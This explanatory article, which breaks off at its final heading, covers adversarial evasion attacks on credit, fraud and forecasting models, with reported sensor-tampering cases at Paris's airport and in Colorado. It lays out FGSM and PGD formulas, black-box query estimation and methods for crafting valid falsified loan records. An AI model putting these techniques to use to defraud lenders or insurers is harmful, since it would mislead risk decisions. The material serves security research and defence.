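# Adversarial manipulation of input data in AI risk prediction and scenario forecasting

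## What does it mean to manipulate the inputs of a risk model?

Adversarial manipulation of inputs means altering the data that go into a risk model or forecasting system so that its output is wrong, without changing the model itself. A risk model uses data about a person, an asset or a place to estimate how likely or how severe a bad outcome is. Banks use risk models to judge whether a borrower will default, hospitals use them to spot patients who are getting worse, and grid operators use similar software to forecast power demand. Some systems instead produce a scenario output, a description of one or more possible futures. Examples include a weather service's ensemble of forecasts and a run of a digital twin, a computer replica of a machine or plant that is kept up to date with live data.

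The idea is older than its use against risk models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to construct misleading inputs for neural networks. Much of the later research has dealt with images. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) identifies 53 papers that introduce or apply attacks on tabular data, the rows and columns that hold loans, payments and patient records.

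### From a measurement to a decision

A loan applicant declares an income of $64,000, and a credit bureau supplies a list of the applicant's debts. The application reaches the lender through a website or a broker. The lender's software then turns the data into features, the numbers used as inputs to the model. It divides monthly debt payments by income, rescales each figure to lie between 0 and 1, and fills in missing values. The model combines the features into a score, perhaps a 10% probability of default, and the lender rejects the application because the score is above its 8% threshold. A forecast of power demand follows the same path, except that the data comes from meters and thermometers and the decision is how much generation to have ready.

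*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes machine-learning systems in general as a pipeline of this kind, open to interference at every stage. At the start, an applicant can overstate income, or someone can warm the air around a thermometer so that an accurate reading creates a misleading record. In transit, a broker can edit the form or an intruder can change a meter's message. The opportunities during processing are less obvious. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) used 396,030 loans from the platform Lending Club. Nearly a tenth of the records lacked the number of mortgage accounts, and the researchers filled each gap with the average for borrowers who had a similar number of accounts overall. This is ordinary practice, but it lets anyone who can cause a blank in such a field replace a true value with an average one.

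After the input stage, an intruder could change the model's parameters, overwrite the stored score or raise the threshold, and a dishonest employee could override the decision. Access controls and audit logs exist for such cases. They help little against a false declaration or a misleading sensor, because every component downstream still works as designed.

### Evasion, poisoning and ordinary error

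An evasion attack, the subject here, changes the data given to a finished model so that its output is wrong. Data poisoning changes the data that a model learns from, so that it learns something false. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish both from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the parameters, and exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. An ordinary error, such as a stuck sensor or a mistyped salary, may distort an estimate as much as an attack would, but nobody chose its direction, and most of what follows depends on that difference.

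Evasion and poisoning can overlap. Some systems keep learning while in use, and Papernot and colleagues warn that a stream of crafted inputs can slowly alter them, so one false record may mislead the current model and also affect its later training. The terms can be confused too. Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, train and select a model of household power use before attacking it, but describe the attack as poisoning the inputs to training. Checking whether the model had stopped learning before the data changed helps distinguish the two.

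Honest adaptation differs from manipulation because the record stays true. A borrower who pays down a credit card before applying changes the input and improves the score, but the lender's risk has probably fallen too. The perturbation, the difference between the true input and the altered one, is zero. A borrower who falsely reports a smaller balance may produce identical features, so only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases. Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example in the other direction: switching "employed" to "unemployed" changes a single field, but an applicant who really has lost a job is a worse risk, and a refusal would be right. A borrower who repays the day before the lender checks and borrows again the day after falls in a grey area. This borrower is gaming the measure without falsifying the data, which are true on the day of the check, but the lender may still lose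 money.

### Goals, knowledge and budget

Attackers can have different reasons for wanting a wrong estimate. A borrower wants to hide a risk, while someone who sells reserve power might want to invent one, such as a demand peak that never comes. An attacker could also keep total forecast demand the same but shift some of it from one district to another. The technical literature mainly distinguishes between targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong answer, and untargeted attacks, for which any wrong answer will do. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on eleven datasets in the untargeted way, so it counts making a safe borrower look risky as a success, even though no applicant wants that. Success rates from untargeted tests measure how fragile a model is, but they are a poor guide to what a fraudster would gain.

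Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Many real attackers would fall between the two, for instance if they know the type of model and have similar data. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, but defend white-box tests as a way to find the worst case.

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the data may change. If δ is the perturbation, the usual condition is ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the bars stand for a chosen measure of size. This is often the largest change to any single feature, but it can also be the overall distance or the number of fields changed. The value of ε means very little until it is converted back into the original units, such as dollars or degrees. In the raw Lending Club data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used, for example, annual income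 runs from 0 to about $8.7 million, with a median of $64,000. If this range were rescaled to 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 would permit a change of about $870,000. The researchers removed implausible values before rescaling, which should lower that figure.

### Why many small changes add up

Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, makes the arithmetic visible. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w and adds up the results:

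log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Here b is a constant, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default. Suppose the model has 100 features, each weighted 0.1, and an attacker moves each feature by 0.05. If every move is in the harmful direction, the log-odds shift by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. If a coin toss sets each direction, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is √100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05.

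| How the 100 features move | Shift in log-odds | Estimated default risk |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 10.0% |
| All in the direction that raises risk | +0.5 | 15.5% |
| All in the direction that lowers risk | −0.5 | 6.3% |
| Random directions, typical result | ±0.05 | 9.6% or 10.5% |

With the lender's threshold at 8%, the chosen perturbation turns a refusal into an approval, but a typical random one does not. An applicant whose predicted risk starts at 30% would see it fall only to about 21% and would still be refused.

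In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule that the worst shift for n features of average weight m is εmn, which grows as features are added even if ε, the limit on each one, stays the same. For risk models, n should count only the fields that the attacker can change. Niewzwaag and colleagues allowed their attacks to change six. In the example above, changing six fields would move the log-odds by 0.03 and the risk from 10% to 9.7%, which is too little to be of much use to an attacker. Real weights are unequal, though, so six fields with large weights can matter more than ninety with small ones.

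### Finding the harmful direction

In a logistic regression the harmful direction is simply the sign of each weight. A neural network has no single weight per feature, but it has a gradient: for each feature, the rate at which some quantity changes when that feature moves a little. Training already relies on gradients of a loss J, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one, y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x and moves every feature by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

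x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

An applicant seeking approval would replace y with "will repay" and change the inputs in the opposite direction, to lower the loss. For logistic regression the method is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the same limit per feature raises the loss more. In a test of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised a logistic regression model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

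A network's gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget and takes many small steps of size α, recomputing the gradient each time:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵢ, y)))

Proj moves any feature that has gone outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Niewzwaag and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.1. Against their logistic regression, PGD gave the same results as FGSM, as expected, because a linear model's gradient never changes sign. More surprisingly, He and colleagues found that FGSM often did about as well as PGD against neural networks too, on purely numerical datasets.

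It is less clear why neural networks are so easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to the networks' nearly linear behaviour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that idea and found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This contradicts the explanation, but not the evidence that FGSM works. The 100-feature sum is therefore exact for a linear score but only a rough guide for more complicated ones.

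A black-box attacker has no access to the model's gradient but can estimate it if the system returns a score. The attacker nudges each feature up and down in turn and notes how the score changes. With 100 features, a single step takes 200 queries. If the system returns only "approved" or "refused", the attacker can start from a record that gets the desired answer and move it towards the true record while the answer holds. The attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that, since the same perturbation may work on the original. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to an open online service, but is unlikely to manage it with a lender who takes one application a month from each person.

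Actual attackers may not use optimisation to manipulate inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 examples as uncertain. Researchers picked out 100 evasive examples from these and found that the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

### Why passing a noise test proves little

Engineers routinely check a model by adding random errors to its inputs. In the 100-feature example, random errors produce at least half of the worst shift only if 75 or more of the 100 coin tosses fall the harmful way, which happens about once in 3.5 million tries. A stress test with a million random perturbations would probably miss a shift that large.

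Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this result. If a model has d features and its decision boundary is not too curved, random noise must be roughly √d times as large as the best-chosen perturbation to change the answer. With 100 features, this gives the tenfold gap in the table. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculated a gap of at least 15 times for a linear model with 2,500 features. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that, in some settings, the chance that a random perturbation causes an error shrinks exponentially as features are added, even when a deliberately chosen one succeeds. It also describes a setting in which this chance does not vanish.

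Training on random noise fails for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs. After training with random noise of the same maximum size, it still misclassified 86.2%, or 90.4% with a second type of noise. Adversarial training, which uses inputs generated by the attack as training examples, reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

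Credit data show a similar pattern. In tests by Niewzwaag and colleagues, a logistic regression predicted about 17,200 defaults among some 62,600 loans. FGSM, used to make bad loans look good, cut that to about 15,900. Random corruption, which flipped some values to their minimum or maximum, raised it to about 18,700. The noise hurt the model's overall ranking of loans about as much as the attack did, but it pushed the lender towards too much caution instead of too little. Training on the noise barely changed the logistic regression's resistance to FGSM and slightly lowered the neural network's. This comparison is not conclusive on its own, because flipping values to their extremes is much cruder than FGSM's changes, but the digit experiment matched the sizes of the changes and points the same way.

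### How records and sensor readings differ from images

Each field in a record has a meaning and must make sense beside other fields, whereas a slightly overbright pixel means nothing to a person looking at the picture. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that attackers cannot change some fields, such as a date of birth, that others accept only certain values, and that rules link fields to one another. An income that does not fit the stated job may prompt a phone call even if the model accepts it. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that assess financial fraud, adds that a lender or payment firm can often reject an invalid record before the model runs.

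Methods borrowed from image research ignore these rules unless someone builds them in. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran a black-box search on 1,000 records with a field that must hold exactly one of several options. Switching the option in every record could produce at most 2,000 changes, but the unconstrained search produced counts that no set of valid records could yield. A version that enforced the rules produced valid records and took little extra time. Attacks are therefore still possible under the rules, but success rates from unconstrained tests include many records that a simple validity check would reject.

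The linear attack is strong because it spreads small changes over every field, but this can also make a record look odd. On the Adult dataset, which mixes numbers and categories, He and colleagues found that FGSM and PGD turned nearly every record into a statistical outlier at a budget of 0.3. DeepFool, which seeks the smallest change that flips the model's answer, turned 20% to 46% of records into outliers, depending on the model.

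Sensor readings are closer to pixels, since they are continuous numbers and a little noise is normal. But they follow one another in time, they must obey physical laws, and a second instrument often measures the same thing. The household data that Krishan and colleagues attacked include voltage, current and active power. A house drawing 5 amperes at 240 volts cannot use more than 1.2 kilowatts, so a reading of 1.5 kilowatts must be false even if the series looks smooth. Krishan and colleagues plotted their altered series and judged the changes hard to see with the naked eye. That would be a reasonable test of stealth for an image, but a control room can also check whether the reported power exceeds the voltage multiplied by the current.

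## Has anyone falsified sensor data for gain outside the laboratory?

Two farmers in Colorado admitted tampering with rain gauges to collect crop insurance, and French police are investigating whether someone tampered with a thermometer at Paris's largest airport. Neither case was an attack on an AI system, but they show who might want to falsify a reading and how little skill it can take.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

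Polymarket is a website where people bet on real-world events, including the highest temperature in a city on a given day. Until April 2026 it settled its Paris temperature bets with readings from a station at Charles de Gaulle airport owned by Météo-France, the national weather service. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April the temperature readings there jumped by 4°C and 5°C, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), and each jump set the high for the day. On 15 April the reading had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling as usual when it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity plunged at about the same time, which is consistent with either natural or artificial heating because relative humidity falls when air warms. But the analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded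 the jump, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

One trader had staked $119 that day against a high of 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. Those figures imply a price of about half a cent per dollar of payout, so other bettors considered the outcome almost impossible. The bet on 6 April, a stake of less than $30 on a high of 21°C, made $13,990, according to MyToken's *Prediction Markets' Manipulation Problem Deepens as France Probes Weather Rigging*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, puts both winning bets at 22°C but gives similar sums of $14,000 and $20,000.

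The odds were so long because the warm part of the day was over. That is the best time to bet for someone who can change the reading, though an honest forecaster has little left to gain by then. At a price of half a cent per dollar of payout, a scheme needs to work only about once in 180 attempts to cover its stakes. According to the Irish Examiner, at least one bet seems to have come just before a spike.

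The contract was also easier to manipulate because it paid on the day's maximum, which a single brief reading can set. The jump on 15 April raised the maximum by 3.1°C. If the thermometer had read 5°C too high for an hour, the day's average would have risen by only about 0.2°C.

Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, reported both spikes to Météo-France. So did Ruben Hallali, who was monitoring the station for clients at the airport. Hallali is a meteorologist whose company certifies insurance that pays out automatically when the weather meets a stated condition. Bettors also complained. Bubblemaps found that the $119 stake was 20 times the trader's usual bet. The trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

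The evidence from the instrument is stronger than the lucky long shot and the suspicious deletion, which do not prove fraud. Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police after its technicians inspected the station. It told DL News that the complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the sensor data, but it has not said what the technicians found. The popular story that someone used a hairdryer began as speculation on internet forums. It is feasible, since the sensor stands on a public road according to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*, but nobody has confirmed it.

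According to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a statement from the French gambling regulator ANJ, the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and entrusted it to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime. In mid-July the regulator named no suspect and said only that the sensors "may have been hacked", so the tampering is still only suspected. It also complained that Polymarket had no system for verifying its users' identities, which would make it harder to link a bet to a person near the thermometer. On 16 July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block the site on the ground that it promotes illegal gambling, and Polymarket (2026) announced a legal challenge in August.

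Polymarket had already moved its Paris bets on 19 April to a station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. This shifted the incentive to tamper from one thermometer to another.

### The Colorado rain gauges

The Colorado Sun describes a US government programme that insures pasture and forage crops against low rainfall. The government divides the land into squares 17 miles across, each with at least four reliable weather stations. A farmer chooses two important months and a trigger, such as 80% of the long-term average rainfall. If the rainfall index for the square is below the trigger, the policy pays, even if the grass grew well. A policy that could pay $2,000 costs about $200. The government covers roughly half of that, and the farmer's share is due only at the end of the season.

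This design saves the government from inspecting fields, but it makes the gauges worth tampering with. Suppose the index were a plain average of four gauges and normal rain fell on all of them. If one gauge recorded nothing, the average would fall to 75% of normal, enough to trigger a policy set at 80%. If rainfall were 90% of normal everywhere, that gauge would only have to record 50% to trigger the policy.

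Between July 2016 and June 2017, Patrick Esch, Ed Dean Jagers and others covered or damaged rain gauges in southeastern Colorado so that they recorded too little rain, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*. Some of the gauges belonged to the federal weather agency. The methods needed no technical knowledge. Jagers typically laid a blade from farm machinery over the gauge. The Colorado Sun reports that the group had collected about $3 million in insurance payments by the end of June 2017.

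Each false reading looked plausible on its own. The gauges send a signal for every hundredth of an inch of rain, so a covered gauge sends nothing, just as it would on a dry day. Forecasters were puzzled because storm clouds kept passing over gauges that recorded no rain. Technicians found cut wires and blocked funnels, and had filed more than a dozen repair reports by the end of April 2017. Jennifer Stark, who ran the regional weather office, told The Colorado Sun that it had not occurred to her or her staff that people were responsible. She has not seen another case in 31 years with the weather service.

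The weather service learned why the gauges had failed when investigators from the Department of Agriculture, who had noticed warning signs in the insurance data, visited Stark's office to compare what the two agencies had seen. The investigators knew who had been paid and the weather office knew which gauges had failed, but neither had enough information to recognise the fraud alone.

Proving the fraud took years longer. Mark Fox, a farmhand who had covered gauges for Esch, repeatedly extorted money from Esch in return for silence. In December 2020 Fox became the whistleblower in a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which gives informants a share of what the government recovers. Prosecutors indicted both farmers in May 2023, and both pleaded guilty. Esch received two months in prison and Jagers six. Together they agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle the civil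 claims. In the settlement, they admitted no liability beyond their guilty pleas. Fox died in 2023 after escaping from jail, and his estate received about $500,000.

### Why nobody needed a model

In both places, payouts depended on a few instruments that people could walk up to. The payout rules were also simple. A higher reading raises a daily maximum and a blocked gauge lowers a rainfall total, so nobody had to calculate how to change the readings. When a risk model combines many features, it can be hard to guess which input changes would do harm. That gives an attacker a reason to compute them, as researchers have done with AI weather forecasts.

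The Paris incident may have taken more skill than a crude prank. Hallali told the French broadcaster BFMTV that one could imagine the involvement of "someone with a good understanding of how the sensors work", The Connexion reports. That understanding would be of a thermometer rather than of any forecasting software.

Neither scheme required subtle falsification. A bettor only has to go undetected until one contract settles, and the insured farmers only had to do so for one season. A fraudster who wanted to mislead a lender or a grid operator every month would have to be more careful.

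The damage can also spread beyond the person who pays out. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the readings from Charles de Gaulle for take-offs and landings, and Hallali warned that errors in them could be dangerous. In Colorado, federal agents had to consider that innocent farmers with policies in the affected squares may have been paid for a drought that never happened. Any forecasting model that used the same readings would also have taken in the error, even if nobody had targeted the model.

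The incentive to falsify weather data is growing. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that weather betting on Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket, has grown by 500% in a year and is on course for $1.1 billion in annual volume. The bets pay out on a measurement, which can be falsified even though, as Gil notes, people have very little control over the weather itself. In August, Kalshi began settling its bets on New York's daily high with data from The Weather Company, a private forecaster, instead of the National Weather Service. Whether this makes the result harder to falsify depends on how many instruments the company uses to produce its figure.

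### Do real attackers compute their perturbations?

In the position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose. Their evidence includes the phishing pages described earlier.

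That example is an imperfect measure of what attackers do, because the researchers drew their evasive pages from those the detector had marked as uncertain. A well-computed perturbation can make a model confident in the wrong answer, and a page altered this way would never have entered the sample. The study shows that simple evasion works in practice, but it could easily have missed more sophisticated attacks.

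Simple evasion is not rare. According to Vassilev and colleagues, ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US government agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its selfie check between June 2020 and January 2021. People wore masks, held up pictures of someone else or used deepfakes. The attempts targeted a machine-learning system, and many of the applicants had a financial motive because they wanted benefits. But the count includes only attempts the company noticed, and they involved faces rather than loan records or sensor readings.

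Very few computed attacks on risk models and forecasting systems have been publicly documented. One explanation is that such attacks are rare. A borrower can invent an income more easily than calculate a perturbation across six fields, and the invented income may work just as well. Many attackers also lack the access or the queries that a computed attack needs. On this view, criminals choose the easiest method that works, and simpler methods than computed attacks have worked so far.

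The other explanation is that such attacks happen and nobody recognises them. Lenders expect some bad loans, so a default on a falsified application doesn't stand out, and an operator sees a wrong demand forecast as ordinary error. A perturbation designed to look ordinary also leaves no physical damage for a technician to find. Many organisations were poorly equipped to look for attacks. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. That survey is now old, and a lack of tools is not evidence of attacks, but it makes the absence of reported attacks less reassuring.

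The scarcity of public reports is stronger evidence that attacks are rare when each attack is more likely to come to light. If each attack had a 1% chance of being reported, a hundred independent attacks would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing no reports. If the chance were 50%, ten attacks would produce at least one report 99.9% of the time. The thin record is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks on closely watched systems, such as a thermometer followed by bettors and an insurer's meteorologist. It is much weaker evidence against attacks on a lender that never investigates why individual loans went bad.

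The Colorado case suggests that even crude falsification can go unnoticed for a long time. Fox said the scheme had been running since at least 2010, about six years before the period covered by the guilty pleas. His word alone is weak evidence, because he was an extortionist with a financial interest in a larger fraud. Prosecutors looked into the other years but ran into statutes of limitations. Official audits may not settle the question either. The Department of Agriculture reported no fraud-related errors in its review of 2022 crop insurance payments, but a check of the paperwork would not reveal a false rainfall figure if the insurer had applied the formula to it correctly.

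The first explanation has more direct support, because investigators of real evasion have mostly found simple methods. But attackers chose those methods under the defences of the time, and their choices could change. The suspected tampering in Paris produced a jump of 5°C in 12 minutes, which enthusiasts spotted in public data. If settlement systems begin to reject such jumps, or to compare each station with its neighbours, a bettor who wants to cheat will need to make a smaller and better-chosen change.

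## How can a loan or payment record be altered so that its risk score changes?

A loan application is harder to falsify convincingly than a rain gauge reading because it has dozens of fields, which the lender's software can compare with one another before the model scores the application. To get past these checks, a false application must be a feasible record, one that obeys every rule a real record must obey. Researchers have handled this requirement differently, so the same model can look safe in one test and almost defenceless in another.

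### Three limits on a false record

Each field accepts only certain values. A loan amount must be positive, and a Lending Club loan runs for either 36 or 60 months. Categories need more care because models usually store them in one-hot form, with a column for each option that holds 1 if the option applies and 0 if it doesn't. A tenant has a 1 under "rent" and a 0 under "own" and "mortgage". An attack designed for images treats these columns as ordinary numbers and may return 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which can't describe a real borrower.

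Rules also link fields to one another. Nobody can have more open credit accounts than accounts in total, and an applicant who doubles the stated income without touching the debts must also halve the ratio of debt to income. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, identified ten such rules in the Lending Club data. They added the rules to the usual budget, so that a perturbation δ of a record x counts only if

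‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω

where Ω is the full list of rules, including those on single fields.

Attackers are also limited to mutable features, which are the fields they can actually change. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists self-reported income, repayment amounts and merchant categories as fields that attackers can often change, and account age as one they cannot. Researchers differ on which fields are mutable. Niewzwaag and colleagues let their attacks change a borrower's revolving balance, which is the amount owed on credit cards and similar accounts, while *FraudBench* treats credit-bureau records as fields that attackers cannot change. Lenders normally get revolving balances from a bureau, so a borrower would have to pay off the debt or corrupt the bureau's data to change the figure.

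### The instalment rule

The monthly payment on an ordinary loan follows from three other fields:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

Here L is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. For a loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, (1.01)³⁶ is about 1.4308 and the instalment is 332.14. If someone changes the amount to 9,500, the instalment must change to 315.54. A record with the new amount and the old instalment describes an impossible loan, and a simple check would reject it.

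An unconstrained attack is likely to produce a record whose fields contradict each other, because it changes each field separately in whichever direction helps the attacker. If a model gave better scores to large loans and to small instalments, the attack would raise the amount and lower the instalment, which is impossible at a fixed rate and term.

*FraudBench* keeps the record consistent by repairing it after every step of the attack. The attack can change the other loan fields, and the program then overwrites the instalment with the value from the formula. The attacker can no longer set the instalment directly but may still gain by changing the other fields. For instance, extending the loan of 10,000 to 60 months cuts the valid instalment to 222.44.

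### Early attacks with valid records

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) adapted three black-box attacks from image research to loans and payments. Their public test used 1,000 German loan applications and XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees into one score. With standard settings, the attacks never succeeded. The software stopped as soon as the risk score fell below 0.5, but the lender's threshold in this test was 0.192, so the lender would still have refused the applicant.

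Once the researchers supplied the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time, but up to 87% of the values they produced were unrealistic. When the researchers then rounded each value to a valid one and locked four fields, including age and credit history, the success rate stayed at 100%. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account cut the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 and turned a refusal into an approval. A lender could catch that false entry by asking for a bank statement.

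Cartella and colleagues also tried the method on a real, unnamed fraud-detection system. They built a substitute model, altered 44 fraudulent transactions to fool it, and submitted them to the real system. The risk score fell for 35 of them, and the system accepted six (13.6%) without human review. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had the training data, which few outsiders would have. Even so, the test is rare evidence that altered records can get past a working system. The success rate fell from 100% on the substitute to 13.6% on the real system, which shows how much less effective the attack is when the attacker has to work from a substitute.

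None of these attacks enforced rules between fields. A later method, CPGD, did so by subtracting a penalty for each broken rule from the quantity it tried to maximize, but it rarely found a valid record that worked. Simonetto and colleagues improved CPGD and combined it with a slower genetic search, naming the result the Constrained Adaptive Attack. The improved version shortens its steps when progress stalls, starts from both the true record and a random one nearby, and repairs any field that a formula determines. If it fails, the genetic search breeds new candidate records from the best ones so far.

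Simonetto and colleagues attacked five kinds of neural network on Lending Club data without changing the 19 features that the platform controls. Before the attacks, each network correctly flagged between 66% and 70% of the bad loans. CPGD did not reduce any of these figures, so testing with CPGD alone would have made the networks seem immune. The new attack cut four of the figures to between 0% and 8%, and the fifth to 54%.

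The repair step made a difference only on the loan data. After the gradient part of the attack, one of the networks, TabNet, still correctly flagged 6% of the bad loans when the attack included the repair step and 30% when it did not. Simonetto and colleagues also found that gradient attacks had no effect on models that detect botnet traffic, where the dataset has 360 rules, but the genetic search reduced one such model's accuracy from 96% to zero.

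### What happens when the rules enter the attack

*FraudBench* uses the gradient part of this attack to measure how much the handling of invalid records matters. It covers four public datasets: loans from Lending Club, online payments from IEEE-CIS, simulated card payments from Sparkov, and real card payments from CCFD. The models are a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the scores of those two and a logistic regression.

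For the neural network, the researchers kept the model, data and budget the same and varied only how they applied the rules. They ran the attack without constraints, discarded the invalid records afterwards, enforced the main rules during the attack, and finally enforced those rules and locked the fields an attacker could not change. The lock, or mask, sets the perturbation of those fields to zero at every step. The table gives the average number of altered records that were valid and changed the model's prediction.

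| Dataset | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Rules enforced during the attack | Rules enforced and immutable fields locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

CCFD is missing from the table because its fields are anonymous mathematical combinations of the original ones, so there were no meaningful rules to enforce.

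A bank that discarded the invalid records afterwards would find about four dangerous loan applications and might underestimate the risk, because an attacker who follows the instalment formula from the start would find 2,832, or about 11% of the roughly 26,800 loans in the test set. This count includes predictions that changed in either direction, so it is not the number of bad borrowers who would get a loan.

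The repair for categories probably makes the attacker look weaker. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can at most lower one category's column from 1 to 0.9 and raise another from 0 to 0.1. The repair then sets the largest column to 1 and the rest to 0, which always restores the original category. On the payment datasets, the repaired attack could therefore change amounts and counts but not categories such as card type. A real fraudster can often change the card type by using a different card.

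### Why locking fields had opposite effects

On Lending Club, using a mask to lock fields against the attacker raised the number of valid successes from 2,071 to 2,832. The mask hardly affected how many predictions the attack could change, but it stopped the attack from producing records that broke the rules. Without the mask, the attack changed about 2,829 predictions, but only 73.2% of them came from valid records. With it, the attack changed 2,832, all from valid records.

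The instalment repair did not enforce other rules, such as the rule that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts. Every record became valid, probably because the attack could not change either number and so could not break that rule. Changing the remaining fields, such as income and loan amount, was enough to mislead the model.

The same calculation gives a very different result on IEEE-CIS. The attack changed about 198 predictions without the mask, 93.7 of them from valid records, but only 4.3 with the mask. The model relied mainly on fields that the mask locked. The dataset has hundreds of fields whose meaning is unclear to outsiders, and *FraudBench* calls its mask for them conservative. If fraudsters can influence some of the locked fields indirectly, the 4.3 figure is too low.

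A model is therefore protected when attackers cannot change its most informative fields. Niewzwaag and colleagues' results on Lending Club support this. They measured ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one, which is 0.5 for random ranking. In a preliminary test that allowed changes to every field, PGD reduced it to 0.74. With changes limited to six fields, the same attack at the same budget reduced it from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.87. Of the numerical fields, the interest rate had the strongest correlation with repayment, but it was not among the six because the platform sets it.

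That is a much milder result than *FraudBench* obtained on loans from the same platform. The numbers are not directly comparable because the two studies allowed changes to different fields, measured their budgets differently, and started with models of very different quality.

### How good was the model before the attack?

*FraudBench* evaluates its models by PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks rare cases such as frauds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of positive cases in the dataset, so the same score can be poor on one dataset and excellent on another.

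| Dataset | Share of positives | Unaltered data | No constraints | Rules enforced | Rules enforced and fields locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 20.0% | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 3.5% | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | 0.6% | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| CCFD | 0.17% | 0.683 | 0.598 | – | – |

The Lending Club model can barely separate good borrowers from bad ones even on unaltered data, scoring 0.308 against about 0.20 for random ranking. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network does about twelve times as well as chance. Scores that lie close together are easy to reorder with small changes, so the collapse on Lending Club may exaggerate what would happen to a lender's best model.

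The attack lowered PR-AUC to 0.105. With this share of defaults, PR-AUC would be about 0.11 if every defaulter ranked as safer than every borrower who repaid, so the attack almost completely reversed the ranking. The reversal was just as complete when altered records had to stay valid and some fields were locked as when there were no constraints.

The result on Sparkov was the opposite. The unconstrained attack made the model's ranking no better than chance, but most of the damage disappeared when the categories had to stay valid. Testing without that constraint would have made the model look far more fragile than it is.

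The CCFD figures are very weak evidence. *FraudBench* used a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that sample, which leaves about ten frauds in the CCFD test set. It ran each experiment with only three random seeds, and the score on unaltered CCFD data had a standard deviation of 0.189 across them.

### Invalid records can mislead in both directions

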